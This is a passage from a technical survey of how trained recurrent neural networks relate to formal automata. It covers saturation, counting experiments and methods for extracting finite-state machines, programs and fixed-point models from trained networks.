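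They also tested whether the values in between carry important information. They rounded updates above 0.9 to +1, those below -0.9 to -1, and the rest to 0, then looked for the words with the most similar updates. For "her", six of the seven nearest words were the same with and without rounding, so the rounded update still reflects the word's grammatical role. But this comparison doesn't measure how well the network would predict text if it ran on rounded values throughout, where rounding errors could build up from step to step.

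The clearest counters appeared when the input contained brackets. Shibata and colleagues put brackets around the phrases in each sentence, then trained one network on the brackets alone and another on the brackets and words together. In each network, one cell tracked the depth of nesting, with correlations of 0.997 and 0.998. For a network trained on Lisp programs, which are full of brackets, the correlation was 0.9995. This cell's value changed in steps of about 1 and ended near -2 after every sentence, so it also indicated when a sentence was over.

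When the brackets carried labels such as "noun phrase" or "verb phrase", no single cell cleanly tracked the depth of one type of phrase, but a weighted sum of cells did. For verb phrases, the correlation between this sum and the depth was 0.983 without words in the input and 0.995 with them. The correlation was weaker for the network trained on raw text.

An LSTM trained on ordinary text can therefore have a memory that looks much like a set of saturated counters. But the evidence that LSTMs use this kind of memory to count comes mainly from networks trained on brackets, where counting was part of the task. These findings also may not apply to newer models with linear state updates, such as Mamba.

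### Do growing weights cause saturation?

Merrill's argument that growing weights push a network towards saturation rests mainly on evidence from transformers. In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) examined 104 snapshots from the training of a version of T5 with 220 million weights. They found the square-root growth in the norm of the weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.

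The proportions between the weights also stabilized. The cosine similarity between successive snapshots quickly approached 1, the value it takes when two sets of weights differ only by a common factor. The argument depends on this condition, because Merrill and colleagues prove that if the weights grow without bound in fixed proportions, the network's output on any given input approaches that of a saturated network.

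To measure how close trained transformers had come to saturation, they then multiplied all the weights by 1,000 and compared the internal representations of 100 sentences before and after. In the final layer, the cosine similarity was at least 0.9 for the large models T5 and XLNet, but only 0.65 for RoBERTa. Before training, it was about 0 for every model except T5. Small transformers with 38 million weights reached 1.00. These similarities are substantial, but a cosine of 0.9 still corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees, and cosine similarity ignores differences in length.

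The growth has a geometric explanation. If an update is at right angles to the current weights, Pythagoras' theorem gives

(new norm)² = (old norm)² + (length of update)²

If updates have constant length and are at right angles to the weights, the squared norm of the weights grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the norm grows as the square root of the number of steps. In T5, the updates were nearly at right angles to the weights. The cosine between them rose to about 0.15 early in training and then fell towards 0.

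The argument is weaker when updates shrink during training. If they shrink fast enough, their squared lengths have a finite sum and, by the same equation, the weights stop growing. T5's learning rate, which scales each update, fell as 1/√t. Under Merrill and colleagues' assumptions about T5, the weights can still grow without limit at this rate, but they could not if the rate fell as 1/t.

Karpathy and colleagues reduced the learning rate of their recurrent networks even faster, multiplying it by 0.95 after each pass through the data beyond the tenth. If the length of an update is proportional to the learning rate, endless training on this schedule would add only about as much to the squared norm of the weights as ten more passes at the full rate. The gates in the upper layers were still nearly binary, so they did not need unlimited weight growth to saturate.

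Weight decay, a common training technique, also hinders saturation. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction λ at each step, so larger weights shrink by more. If the updates have constant length s and are at right angles to the weights, the norm stops growing at about s/√(2λ), and the network stays short of the saturated limit however long it trains.

In experiments they describe as preliminary, Merrill and colleagues varied the weight decay λ in transformers trained for one pass through a small text collection. Large values of λ prevented growth. They conclude that growth is likely at the common setting of 0.01, but they also put the threshold between 0.001 and 0.01, which would mean that 0.01 is large enough to prevent growth.

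The theorem also covers RNNs, so norm growth is a plausible cause of saturation in them, but whether their weights grow in this way still has to be measured. Even if they do, the theorem concerns one input at a time. Longer strings may need larger weights before the network's outputs match those of its saturated version, as they do for an LSTM counter.

### Noise can drive units to their extremes

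Noise is a more direct cause of saturation, and the evidence for it comes from RNNs. When a tanh unit's output is near 0, the curve is steep, so noise in the input passes almost undiminished to the output. Near -1 or +1, the curve is nearly flat, so the same noise barely changes the output. Training with noise can therefore push units toward the extremes, where their outputs are more reliable.

*Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* tests this with simple RNNs of 20 tanh units. The tasks were nine regular languages (those a finite automaton can recognise) and addition in base 2 and base 4. At each step of training, every unit received random noise multiplied by its own previous output, so a unit at 0 received no noise and could stay inactive. Training also penalised large weights, which pulls units towards 0.

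Without noise, a typical unit's output ranged over the whole interval from -1 to +1, but with noise it was always near -1 or +1. In one example, the language was Tomita 3, which forbids an odd-length run of b's after an odd-length run of a's. Only four of the 20 units were active on this task, and the hidden state formed eight tight clusters. The idle units' outputs stayed near 0, which the saturated limit excludes, but their weights were also near 0, so they had little effect.

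Six units were active in the network for base 4 addition, and only one of them fed back into the hidden layer. This unit presumably stores the carry, the only information the network needs from earlier digits.

The states were also stable. Networks trained on strings of at most 100 symbols kept 100% accuracy on strings of a million symbols. This held for Tomita 3 and for a language whose strings start with b and end with a, which requires a network to remember the first symbol throughout. When the researchers disturbed the hidden state, it returned to the expected cluster within a few steps. These networks learned this kind of stability through training, whereas Omlin and Giles had to build it in by hand.

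A standard LSTM started to make mistakes on Tomita 3 after about 300,000 symbols, and much earlier on the other language. The LSTM differed from the noisy networks in both architecture and noise, so this comparison doesn't show how an LSTM trained with noise would do. The noisy networks' recovery from disturbances is better evidence that they behave like automata.

However, units trained without noise in the same experiment used their whole range, which is evidence against the idea that ordinary training is enough to bring a network close to its saturated version. There is good evidence of closeness for the networks trained with noise, some for the upper layers of LSTM language models, and little for first layers. To settle the question for a particular RNN, a researcher could multiply all its weights by 1,000, as Merrill and colleagues did with transformers, and compare the scaled network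 with the original on long strings as well as short ones.

### Can trained networks count?

The theory predicts that LSTMs can learn to count without a fixed limit and that GRUs cannot. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, tested this on two languages with single-layer networks of ten units. Strings in the first language, aⁿbⁿ, have n a's followed by n b's, and a machine needs one counter to recognize them. Strings in the second, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, also end with n c's, which requires a second counter.

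| Language | Network | Largest n in training | First reported error | Rejects correct strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | LSTM | 100 | Above n = 256 | Above n = 256 |
| aⁿbⁿ | GRU | 100 | Above n = 38 | Above n = 198 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | LSTM | 50 | Above n = 100 | Above n = 120 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | GRU | 50 | 9 a's, 10 b's, 12 c's | Above n = 63 |

The LSTMs stayed correct up to at least twice the length of their training strings, while the GRUs made errors even within the training range. For example, the GRU trained on aⁿbⁿ accepted strings with one b too many once n exceeded 38. It had little chance to learn to reject such strings, because Weiss and colleagues made incorrect strings by choosing the number of each letter independently, and only about 2% of those for aⁿbⁿ were off by a single letter.

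They also tested both networks on 1,000 strings per language in which the letter counts were equal or nearly equal. The LSTM classified 100% of the strings correctly for aⁿbⁿ and 98.6% for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, compared with 87.0% and 86.9% for the GRU.

Plots of the internal values show that on aⁿbⁿ, the LSTM used part of its memory to keep a count that rises with the a's and falls with the b's. On aⁿbⁿcⁿ, it used two counters. The GRU's values were much harder to interpret. Weiss and colleagues argue that a GRU can count only by holding its gates at precise values between the extremes, which is hard to learn and to keep stable.

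The LSTM eventually fails because its gates do not saturate fully, so its steps up and down differ slightly in size. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a counter that goes up by 0.99 and down by 0.98, but the real mismatch must have been smaller. If an error of half a count is enough to change the answer, failure at about n = 256 implies a mismatch of roughly 0.002 per pair of letters. The network had learned the algorithm of a saturated LSTM but ran it imprecisely, so this experiment supports the claim about learnability better than the claim about closeness.

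In these languages, a counter goes up and comes down only once. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) used bracket languages, where the counter can change direction any number of times. They trained networks with only three to eight hidden units on 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 52 to 100. At each step, a network had to predict which symbols could come next, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction was right.

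| Task | Simple RNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of bracket | 7.19% | 84.38% | 100% |
| Two kinds, each balanced separately | 2.75% | 93.12% | 99.35% |
| Six kinds, each balanced separately | 0.15% | 85.14% | 98.14% |
| Two kinds, properly nested | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.20% |

These are median scores over ten runs on the longer strings. The first three tasks need only one counter for each kind of bracket, and the LSTMs did very well on them. Even an LSTM with one hidden unit was enough for a single kind of bracket. The last task needs a stack, which a saturated LSTM does not have, and the trained LSTMs failed it.

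The theory does not explain all the results in the table. Saturated simple RNNs and saturated GRUs can recognise the same languages, but on the simplest task the trained simple RNNs scored 7% and the trained GRUs scored 84%. The simple RNNs' median score was only 42% even on short strings. They had only three units for this task, and three saturated units have at most eight states, so their size may explain part of the failure, and problems with training may explain the rest.

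Size could matter for the nested brackets as well. All three architectures failed on strings no longer than those in training, and even the LSTMs had a median of 31%. These networks had four hidden units. Hao's hand-built LSTM needs 2k + 1 units to store k unclosed brackets, so four would be enough for just one. Suzgun and colleagues' networks failed as the theory predicts, but networks this small could have failed for other reasons.

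### Testing the finer distinctions

*A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* makes a subtler prediction from the QRNN's inability to act on its own count. Merrill and colleagues tested it on two languages made of a's and b's. The first contains all strings in which the numbers of the two letters differ by less than five. The second contains all strings that begin with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, whatever comes after.

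According to the theory, an LSTM with one output layer can recognise both languages, but a QRNN with one recurrent layer and one output layer can recognise neither. Adding a second recurrent layer lets the QRNN recognise both, while adding a second output layer helps only with the first language. This is because a single QRNN recurrent layer cannot preserve the result of an early comparison as it reads later symbols, and an output layer cannot recover information that the hidden state has lost.

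Merrill and colleagues trained the networks on 100,000 strings of length 64 and tested them on lengths from 64 to 2,048. Their original results matched the theory closely. The basic QRNN could not fully learn the first language even at length 64. On the second, both QRNNs with a single recurrent layer did no better than always giving the more common answer, while the LSTM and the two-layer QRNN made no errors at length 64.

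But the experiments used the wrong QRNN. The QRNN in the theorems has separate input and forget gates. In the trained version, the input gate equals one minus the forget gate, so the network, like a GRU, cannot count without limit. Its failures are therefore little evidence about the QRNN in the theorems.

They reran the experiments with the right version and reported the results in Appendix H of the updated paper. All four networks now reached 100% on the first language at length 64, although the basic QRNN's accuracy dropped at shorter lengths than the others' did. On the second language, the LSTM and the two-layer QRNN performed similarly at every length, and both QRNNs with one recurrent layer did worse. The ranking did not change, but for the first language it now depended entirely on results for strings longer than those in training.

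Merrill and colleagues argue that longer strings are the better test. In a random string of length 64, the numbers of a's and b's rarely differ by more than 16. (The appendix gives 8, but this seems to use the spread in the number of a's alone.) A network with finitely many states can handle such a narrow range without a true counter. At length 2,048, the typical difference is more than five times as large, so the network has to handle counts that did not occur in training.

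This is a good reason to test on longer strings, but a network that no longer counts correctly can still score well on them by rejecting nearly all of them, because few long random strings belong to the first language. The share that belongs falls from about 47% at length 64 to about 9% at length 2,048.

Noise can test learnability without relying on length alone, because it makes it harder for a network to encode information in precise intermediate values. Merrill (2019) trained networks on a counting task with and without noise. Without noise, the simple RNN scored 100% and the GRU and LSTM 99.9%, so the limits of the saturated versions did not show. With noise, the LSTM stayed at 99.9%, while the simple RNN fell to 49.9% and the GRU to 53.9%.

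Saturated capacity is therefore a fairly good guide to which architectures keep counting correctly under noise or on much longer strings, but a poor one to what a network can learn from clean data at the lengths seen in training. Under those conditions, even a GRU can use graded values, and some trained GRUs store whole sequences in the magnitudes of their activations, a code that saturation would erase.

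## Can a trained recurrent network be rewritten as a finite-state machine or a program?

The saturated limit gives an RNN a finite set of states by changing its weights. Another approach keeps the trained weights and examines the hidden states the network visits. On a few thousand test strings, the network can visit ten thousand different vectors, but many of them may encode the same information, such as that the number of 1s so far is odd. If researchers can group the interchangeable vectors and treat each group as one state, they can rewrite the network as a finite automaton, but it is hard to decide which vectors are interchangeable.

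### Clustering the hidden states

The oldest methods group hidden-state vectors that lie close together. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, use a procedure from the early 1990s. They run the network on many strings, record the hidden state after every symbol, and sort these vectors into clusters. For each cluster and symbol, they count which cluster the network moves to next and keep only the most frequent one. A standard algorithm then minimises the resulting automaton by merging states that give the same result for every possible continuation of the string.

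Early versions formed the groups by rounding. If we cut each unit's range at 0.5, the vector (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) becomes (1, 0, 0). Rounding treats the network as if it were saturated, and each additional unit doubles the number of possible groups. Wang and colleagues instead use k-means, which starts by placing K centres among the vectors. It then assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats these two steps.

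The researcher has to choose K, the number of clusters. Suppose that on the same symbol, the network goes from cluster A to C and from cluster B to D. If K is too small and k-means merges A and B, the merged cluster seems to lead sometimes to C and sometimes to D, although the network is deterministic. Too large a K does less harm, because minimisation removes the surplus states.

Wang and colleagues tested the procedure on the seven Tomita languages, a standard set over two symbols whose smallest automata have three to six states. Extraction was reliable even from networks trained only on short strings. The extracted automaton usually classified strings as accurately as its network, and sometimes more accurately on long strings. Some automata that did not represent the language correctly still outperformed the small networks they came from.

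This helps when the goal is to recover the rule of the language, but it is a problem when the goal is to explain the network. The procedure keeps only the most frequent transitions and discards the rare ones, which may be the steps at which the network's state drifts out of place. The automaton can then explain why the network gets short strings right but not why it fails on long ones.

### Questioning the network with L*

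A state can also be defined by the network's answers rather than its vectors. Two beginnings of a string lead to the same state if the network gives the same answers whenever the same continuation is added to both. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, uses this definition to learn an automaton from a teacher who answers two kinds of question. For a membership query, the teacher says whether a given string belongs to the language. For an equivalence query, the teacher says whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it is not, must supply a counterexample.

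Take the language of all strings of a's and b's that do not contain aaa. The learner first asks about the empty string, a and b. All three belong to the language, so its first proposal is an automaton with one state that accepts everything. The teacher replies with the counterexample aaa. The learner adds this string and its beginnings to a table, then looks for endings that tell them apart:

| Beginning | No ending | Ending a | Ending aa |
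|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| a | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| aa | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| aaa | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The four rows differ, so the automaton needs four states. Reading the letter b after any of the first three beginnings leads back to the first row, and no letter leads out of the last row. This automaton, the second one proposed, is correct.

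Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, use a trained RNN as the teacher for an algorithm that learns an automaton. To answer a membership query (whether the network accepts a given string), they only have to run the network on the string. Equivalence queries (whether a proposed automaton matches the network) are harder because there are infinitely many strings to compare. Weiss and colleagues answer them with a finite abstraction of the network, which divides the space of hidden states into regions and treats each region as one state. If the abstraction and the proposed automaton classify a string differently, they run the network on that string to find out which is wrong. The string is then either a counterexample for the learner or evidence that the regions need to be smaller.

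They report that this method extracts accurate automata even from networks with large state vectors. However, the abstraction also simplifies the network, so it could match the proposed automaton while the network behaves differently from both.

L* also shows only what a network computes, not how. For the network that solves parity by counting every 1, it would return the two-state parity machine, which does not keep a count.

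### Merging states in a tree

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, use both the network's outputs and its hidden states, and avoid equivalence queries, which can take a lot of computation. They begin with a prefix tree, an automaton with one state for each prefix of the strings in a sample. The string ab, for example, contributes states for the empty string, a and ab. Each state is labeled with the network's output for that prefix and the hidden state the network reaches there. The tree reproduces the network's outputs on the sample but does not predict them for other strings.

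The method then merges two states if the network accepts both or rejects both, and the cosine similarity of their hidden states exceeds 1 - κ for a small number κ. The merged state keeps the transitions of both. For example, if the language consists of ab repeated any number of times, the network accepts both the empty string and ab. If the hidden states after these two strings are similar enough, merging the corresponding automaton states turns the path between them into a loop. The automaton then accepts abab and all longer repetitions, even if the sample contained none of them.

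A finite-state machine for the language of strings without aaa needs different states for the empty string, a and aa. The network should give the same output, accept, for all three, so only its hidden states can distinguish them.

Merrill and Tsilivis trained simple RNNs with 100 units on strings of 100 symbols, then extracted automata from trees built on strings of only 10 symbols. The automata matched the networks on all seven Tomita languages. Extraction improved with more strings. It also improved when they kept training a network that was already perfectly accurate, because the extra training compressed its set of internal states.

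They justify the similarity test by saturation. In a fully saturated network with d units, two different states differ in the sign of at least one unit, so their cosine similarity is at most 1 - 2/d, or 0.98 for 100 units. Any two states more similar than that must be the same. Merrill and Tsilivis prove that the test also works close to saturation, provided that

√κ < √2 × (1/√d - ε)

Here ε is the greatest distance between a hidden state and its saturated version, with both scaled to length 1. For 100 units, ε has to be below 0.1. This is strict, because one idle unit at 0 among 99 saturated ones puts ε slightly above 0.1, and most units in the noise-trained networks with tight clusters were idle.

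Merrill and Tsilivis cite measurements of LSTM and GRU gates by Karpathy and colleagues as evidence that trained RNNs come close to saturation. The simple RNNs in this experiment have no gates, but extraction worked with a very small κ and no prior measurement of saturation, so tight clusters may be enough wherever they lie. For LSTMs, which can count, Merrill and Tsilivis suggest extracting a counter machine instead, since a finite automaton could only approximate one.

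### Fool's gold

K-means returns K clusters for any network, even one that doesn't work like an automaton. Kolen (1993) argued in *Fool's Gold* that extraction can produce illusory finite-state descriptions, both because the observer imposes discrete measurements on a continuous system and because the system is sensitive to initial conditions.

The leaky latch with ρ = 0.5 illustrates the trouble with discrete measurements, because the machine an observer finds depends on where they divide the states. Once the first nonzero input (+1 or -1) has arrived, the absolute value of the state is at least 0.46 right after a nonzero input and at most 0.43 right after a 0. Dividing the states at 0 gives a two-state machine that records whether the last nonzero input was +1 or -1. Adding divisions at 0.45 and -0.45 gives a four-state machine that also records whether that input came at the latest step.

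If the extra divisions are at 0.3 and -0.3 instead, the same input can take the same machine state to different next states. After a single +1, a 0 moves the network's state from 0.46 to 0.23, which is below 0.3. After several +1s, a 0 moves it from 0.89 to 0.42, which is still above 0.3. All three machines come from the same network, and the third looks random although the network is deterministic.

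Minimisation reduces the machines to the same two states if the output depends only on the sign of the state. But if the output also depends on how recently the last +1 or -1 arrived, finer divisions keep revealing more distinct states, so there is no correct number of states.

If a network is sensitive to initial conditions, small differences between its hidden states grow, so two states in the same cluster can end up in different clusters after the same input. Korsky and Berwick's bracket code has this property because every closing bracket doubles any difference. Halving the width of the clusters delays the split by only one step.

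The best reply to Kolen's second worry is to show that a network's updates shrink small differences. Omlin and Giles proved this for the networks they built, and the noise-trained networks returned to the expected cluster after a disturbance, so the worry does not apply to networks like these.

Wang and colleagues answered him differently, by training several networks whose hidden states started from different random values. The starting values made very little difference to extraction. This shows that the result is repeatable, but it does not directly test whether nearby states drift apart later in a run. The Tomita languages are also an easy case, because a correct finite automaton exists for each.

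Older evidence supports Kolen's view. Zeng and colleagues noticed in 1993 that clusters became unstable when the hidden states came from longer sequences, according to Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024) in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*.

### Do the clusters match real states?

Muškardin and colleagues carried out the most thorough test of clustering. They trained simple RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs on 59 regular languages and 15 context-free ones, which generally require a stack. Each network learned from 50,000 strings of up to 15 symbols. They then ran each network alongside the correct automaton on 2,000 more strings and labelled each of the roughly 10,000 hidden states with the automaton's state at that moment. The analysis covers the 1,950 networks that reached at least 80% accuracy.

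They score each cluster by its ambiguity:

ambiguity = - Σ p_q log p_q

Here p_q is the share of the cluster's vectors that belong to automaton state q, and the base of the logarithm is the number of states. A cluster whose vectors all belong to one state scores 0, and one that mixes all states equally scores 1. A clustering is perfect if every cluster scores 0, even if several clusters belong to the same state, because minimisation can merge them later.

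The table shows how often each method was perfect, where n is the number of states in the smallest correct automaton. For the context-free languages, the labels record only the machine's current control state, from a finite set, and ignore the stack.

| Method | Regular languages (1,350 networks) | Context-free languages (600 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, trained on the true labels | 91% | 7% |
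| K-means with n clusters | 4% | 0% |
| K-means with 8n clusters | 58% | 2% |
| Mean shift, narrowest setting | 99% | 43% |

For regular languages, the first two rows are consistent with each other. Logistic regression usually succeeds in separating the true states with flat boundaries. K-means with one cluster per state almost always fails, so a single automaton state seems to occupy a region containing several clusters.

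Mean shift, which finds dense regions without being told how many there are, has an almost perfect score that means little. For a quarter of the networks, it produced at least 500 clusters from about 2,500 vectors. That is an average of about five vectors or fewer per cluster, and clusters that small are easily unambiguous.

Clustering therefore works for many networks trained on regular languages, especially accurate ones. The correlation between accuracy and ambiguity was -0.80 for regular languages but -0.01 for context-free languages, so a network trained on a context-free language could be accurate without clusters that match the labels. Adding the top symbol or the height of the stack to the labels barely helped. Muškardin and colleagues expect the match to be even worse for natural language, although nobody has a correct automaton for comparison.

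### Superstates

An earlier study found a looser match even for regular languages. Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, trained RNNs on about 500 randomly generated regular languages whose smallest automata had up to 14 states. They then trained decoders to predict the automaton's state from the network's hidden state. Accuracy was generally not very high and fell as the automata grew. Nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones.

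Decoding improved when they let the decoder treat certain states as the same. Their algorithm tries merging each pair of the automaton's states into a "superstate", keeps the merger that gives the highest decoding accuracy, and repeats. Any merger makes decoding easier, so they compared their mergers with random ones. Theirs gave clearly higher accuracy, and a few were usually enough to reach 90%.

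Many superstates made sense. In a language of simple email addresses, the first merger joined two states that both stand for a run of letters from a to d, but at different places in the address. In a language of dates, most mergers joined states that occur at the same position in the string.

The merged automaton accepts extra strings, so it is no longer equivalent to the original. For any two states of a minimal automaton, at least one continuation is accepted from one state and rejected from the other, so a network that cannot distinguish the two states must make mistakes. Michalenko and colleagues have some evidence that their networks lost such distinctions, since even a nonlinear decoder with more than enough parameters never fitted its training data perfectly.

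Differences in training may explain why Muškardin and colleagues could separate the states so much more often. Michalenko and colleagues used only 1,000 strings per language and made the incorrect ones by swapping or shuffling the characters of correct ones, so a network could ignore distinctions that these strings rarely tested. Muškardin and colleagues used 50 times as many and trained each network until it was perfect on the validation data for three passes in a row. Superstates may therefore partly reflect incomplete learning, but they still show which distinctions an imperfect network has failed to make.

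### From hidden states to Python code

A few variables can describe a network's memory far more briefly than a long list of states, as with the model that remembers the last four letters. Michaud, Liao and colleagues automated this idea in *Opening the AI black box* (2024) with MIPS, a method that turns a trained RNN into a Python program.

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that performs the task with perfect test accuracy. It then simplifies the weights. If the update is linear, researchers can multiply the hidden state by any invertible matrix without changing the outputs, as long as they adjust the weights to compensate. Training produces one of these equivalent versions more or less at random, so the weights usually look meaningless. MIPS looks for a version in which the entries of the hidden state affect one another as little as possible. It also rounds any weight within 0.01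 of a whole number.

The next step converts hidden states into bits or integers. When the task was adding two binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states formed four tight clusters, which two bits can label. To find integers, MIPS looks for regularly spaced values. For example, 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. If the hidden states encode several integers, they form a grid, which may be slanted and have gaps.

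The update is now a table that gives the new bits or integers for each combination of old values and input. MIPS searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table. For binary addition, it recovered the method taught in school. One variable holds the output bit, which is the exclusive-or of the two input bits and the old carry. The other holds the new carry, which is 1 if at least two of those three bits are 1.

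The simplification step makes the programs much easier to read. For a network trained to add up the last five inputs, the program produced without this step has five variables that affect one another through constants such as 198 and 483. With the step, the five variables hold the last five inputs, each passes its value to the next, and the program adds them up.

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, each of which maps one or two lists of 10 or 20 numbers to a new list. MIPS produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of them. They also asked GPT-4 Turbo to write programs from examples, and it solved 30 tasks but failed 13 that MIPS solved. Most of the tasks MIPS solved involve sums, recalling an earlier input or simple logic on a few bits. MIPS solved addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8.

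All 30 failures were failures of extraction, because Michaud and colleagues had removed every task their networks could not learn perfectly. They describe two main causes. In some networks, noise or nonlinearity put a few wrong integers into the table, so no simple formula fitted it exactly. This happened in the task of computing the difference between the absolute values of successive numbers. Other networks computed with continuous values, as in the tasks of finding the most frequent number so far. Better rounding might fix the first problem, but the second is an example of what Kolen feared, a network that works well but has no discrete states to find.

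MIPS does not need saturation. Its networks use ReLU inside the update and a final linear layer to produce the hidden state, so nothing pushes values towards an upper or lower limit. The integers lie on an evenly spaced grid instead of at the extremes. However, MIPS uses the smallest network it can find, and 16 of the 62 tasks needed only one hidden unit. A network trained for another purpose, with hundreds of spare units, could be much harder to convert.

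A program also allows checks that are difficult to do on a network. Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool to prove that the binary adder is correct for numbers of any length. The proof applies only to the program, so the network it came from could still fail on longer inputs.

### Controllers extracted from recurrent policies

Two papers from 2026 extract finite-state machines from RNN policies, which are networks that choose actions. These policies need memory because each observation shows only part of their surroundings.

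In *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026) learn the stages of a robot's task, such as reaching, grasping and aligning, from recorded demonstrations. They cluster the observations into symbols and train an RNN to summarise the history so far. They then run an extended version of L*, using the demonstrations in place of the teacher, and assign two histories to the same state if their hidden states have a high cosine similarity.

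Their justification relies on saturation, arguing that training gathers the hidden states around centres where every tanh unit is near -1 or +1, so cosine similarity can tell the states apart. But they also train the RNN with a penalty that pulls successive hidden states together within a stage and pushes them apart when the stage changes. This penalty partly produces the clusters, so finding them is little evidence that an RNN trained without it would have them.

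The resulting controller stacked real Lego bricks successfully in 88% of attempts, compared with 59% for a pretrained robot model with more than a hundred times as many parameters. However, the machine supplies only a rough action, which a second neural network corrects. The success rate measures the two together, so it doesn't show how well the machine alone describes the behaviour.

In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) treat the RNN policy as a black box and copy only its choices, without assuming saturation. The copy is a finite-state controller, an automaton whose states, or memory nodes, determine the probability of each action for each observation. Software can calculate the controller's expected reward exactly from a model of the environment, whereas the RNN's expected reward has to be estimated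 from simulations.

Researchers have compared two ways to build a finite-state controller. One forms a prefix tree from recorded runs and merges nodes with statistically similar futures. The other trains a second network whose memory must choose one of a fixed number of nodes at each step, then records its choice for every combination of node and observation. Earlier work rounded the outputs of tanh units to get a discrete memory, but the number of possible nodes then grows exponentially with the number of units.

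Very small controllers often did almost as well as the RNN. In an evasion task with 314,000 states, the RNNs scored 0.85 on average, and controllers with three memory nodes scored 0.84. In a drone task with 520,000 states, the scores were 0.61 and 0.58. These scores show that three states are enough to do the task about as well as the RNN, but the RNN itself may have more than three.

The copies fell further behind when one controller had to handle thousands of variants of an environment. In one such task, the gap widened as the RNN improved. To test whether the copying process caused the gap, Hudák and colleagues removed the discrete layers from the second network so that it could keep a continuous memory. It then performed about as well as the original policy, so the loss came from limiting the memory to a few nodes.

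## What do linear and low-dimensional approximations capture?

A finite-state machine is a poor model of a network that keeps a running average, because the average can take any value in a range. But the network's update may be almost linear in the regions where the hidden state usually lies, or the hidden state may vary along only a few directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions. Linear and low-dimensional approximations use this structure and keep the graded values that rounding and clustering discard.

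Linear updates are attractive because their eigenvalues show how long the network retains information. If an update multiplies the state by 0.99 in some direction, 37% of a value stored there remains after 100 steps. A factor of exactly 1 preserves the value indefinitely, and a factor above 1 makes it grow. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and make the state rotate.

### Fixed points and slow points

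No tanh network has a linear update everywhere, but near a fixed point the update is approximately linear. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, turned this into a general method for trained RNNs. For a network with update F and a constant input u, they measure how fast the hidden state moves:

q(h) = ½ |F(h, u) - h|²

In a network that updates in discrete steps, q measures how far the state moves in one step, although the networks in the original work run in continuous time. q is zero at a fixed point and small at a slow point, where the state drifts too slowly to matter over the length of a task. The method minimises q from many starting states taken from the network's normal runs. Because it minimises q instead of running the network, it can find unstable fixed points, which a running network would move away from.

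The next step is to compute the Jacobian J at each point h*. This is the matrix of derivatives of every entry of the new state with respect to every entry of the old one. Near h*, the update is then roughly

h_t - h* ≈ J (h_{t-1} - h*)

If all the eigenvalues of J are smaller than 1 in absolute value, the state recovers from small disturbances. If some are larger, the state moves away in the corresponding directions. A point that attracts in some directions and repels in others is called a saddle.

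We can try this on the latch with ρ = 2, whose update is h_t = tanh(2(h_{t-1} + 2x_t)). With zero input, its fixed points are about -0.96, 0 and +0.96. The Jacobian is the slope of the update, about 0.17 at the outer points and 2 at the middle one. The table compares the latch with its linear model at +0.96, starting from disturbed states.

| Disturbed state | Next state, latch | Next state, linear model | Where the latch settles | Where the linear model settles |
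|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | +0.96 | +0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.88 | +0.96 | +0.96 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.81 | +0.96 | +0.96 |
| -0.10 | -0.20 | 0.78 | -0.96 | +0.96 |

The linear model is accurate for small disturbances, but it overestimates how well the latch recovers from larger ones and predicts the wrong outcome once the state is below 0. It also doesn't reproduce the latch's function, which is to switch state in response to an input and hold the new state. An input of -1 moves the latch from 0.96 to -0.97, and it stays negative. The linear model drops only to 0.62 and then climbs back, even if we include the slope with respect to the input.

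The fixed point at 0 explains the switch. The slope there is 2, so a small distance from 0 doubles at every step, and positive states move up while negative ones move down. Starting from 0.01, the linear model at 0 correctly predicts 0.16 after four steps. After seven steps it predicts 1.28, but the latch is at 0.80, and a tanh unit can't exceed 1. It takes all three linear models to show the latch's two memories and the threshold between them.

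Jordan, Sokół and Park (2021), in *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems*, found that a GRU with one unit can have the same arrangement. With two units, they found up to 11 fixed points, and also cycles in which the state circles an unstable fixed point forever. A list of fixed points would not reveal such a cycle, and Jordan and colleagues argue that a complete theory must also include global behaviour.

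### What the method found in larger networks

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to store three bits, each set by pulses on its own input. Searching from 600 starting states, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits. Most of the others were saddles with a single unstable direction, which leads to a different stable point on each side.

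To check that the network used the saddles, they varied the strength of a pulse that normally flips one bit. With stronger pulses, the hidden state came closer to a saddle before falling back, until a pulse was strong enough to push it across to the new memory. This is good evidence because it tests the threshold directly instead of inferring it from the positions of the fixed points.

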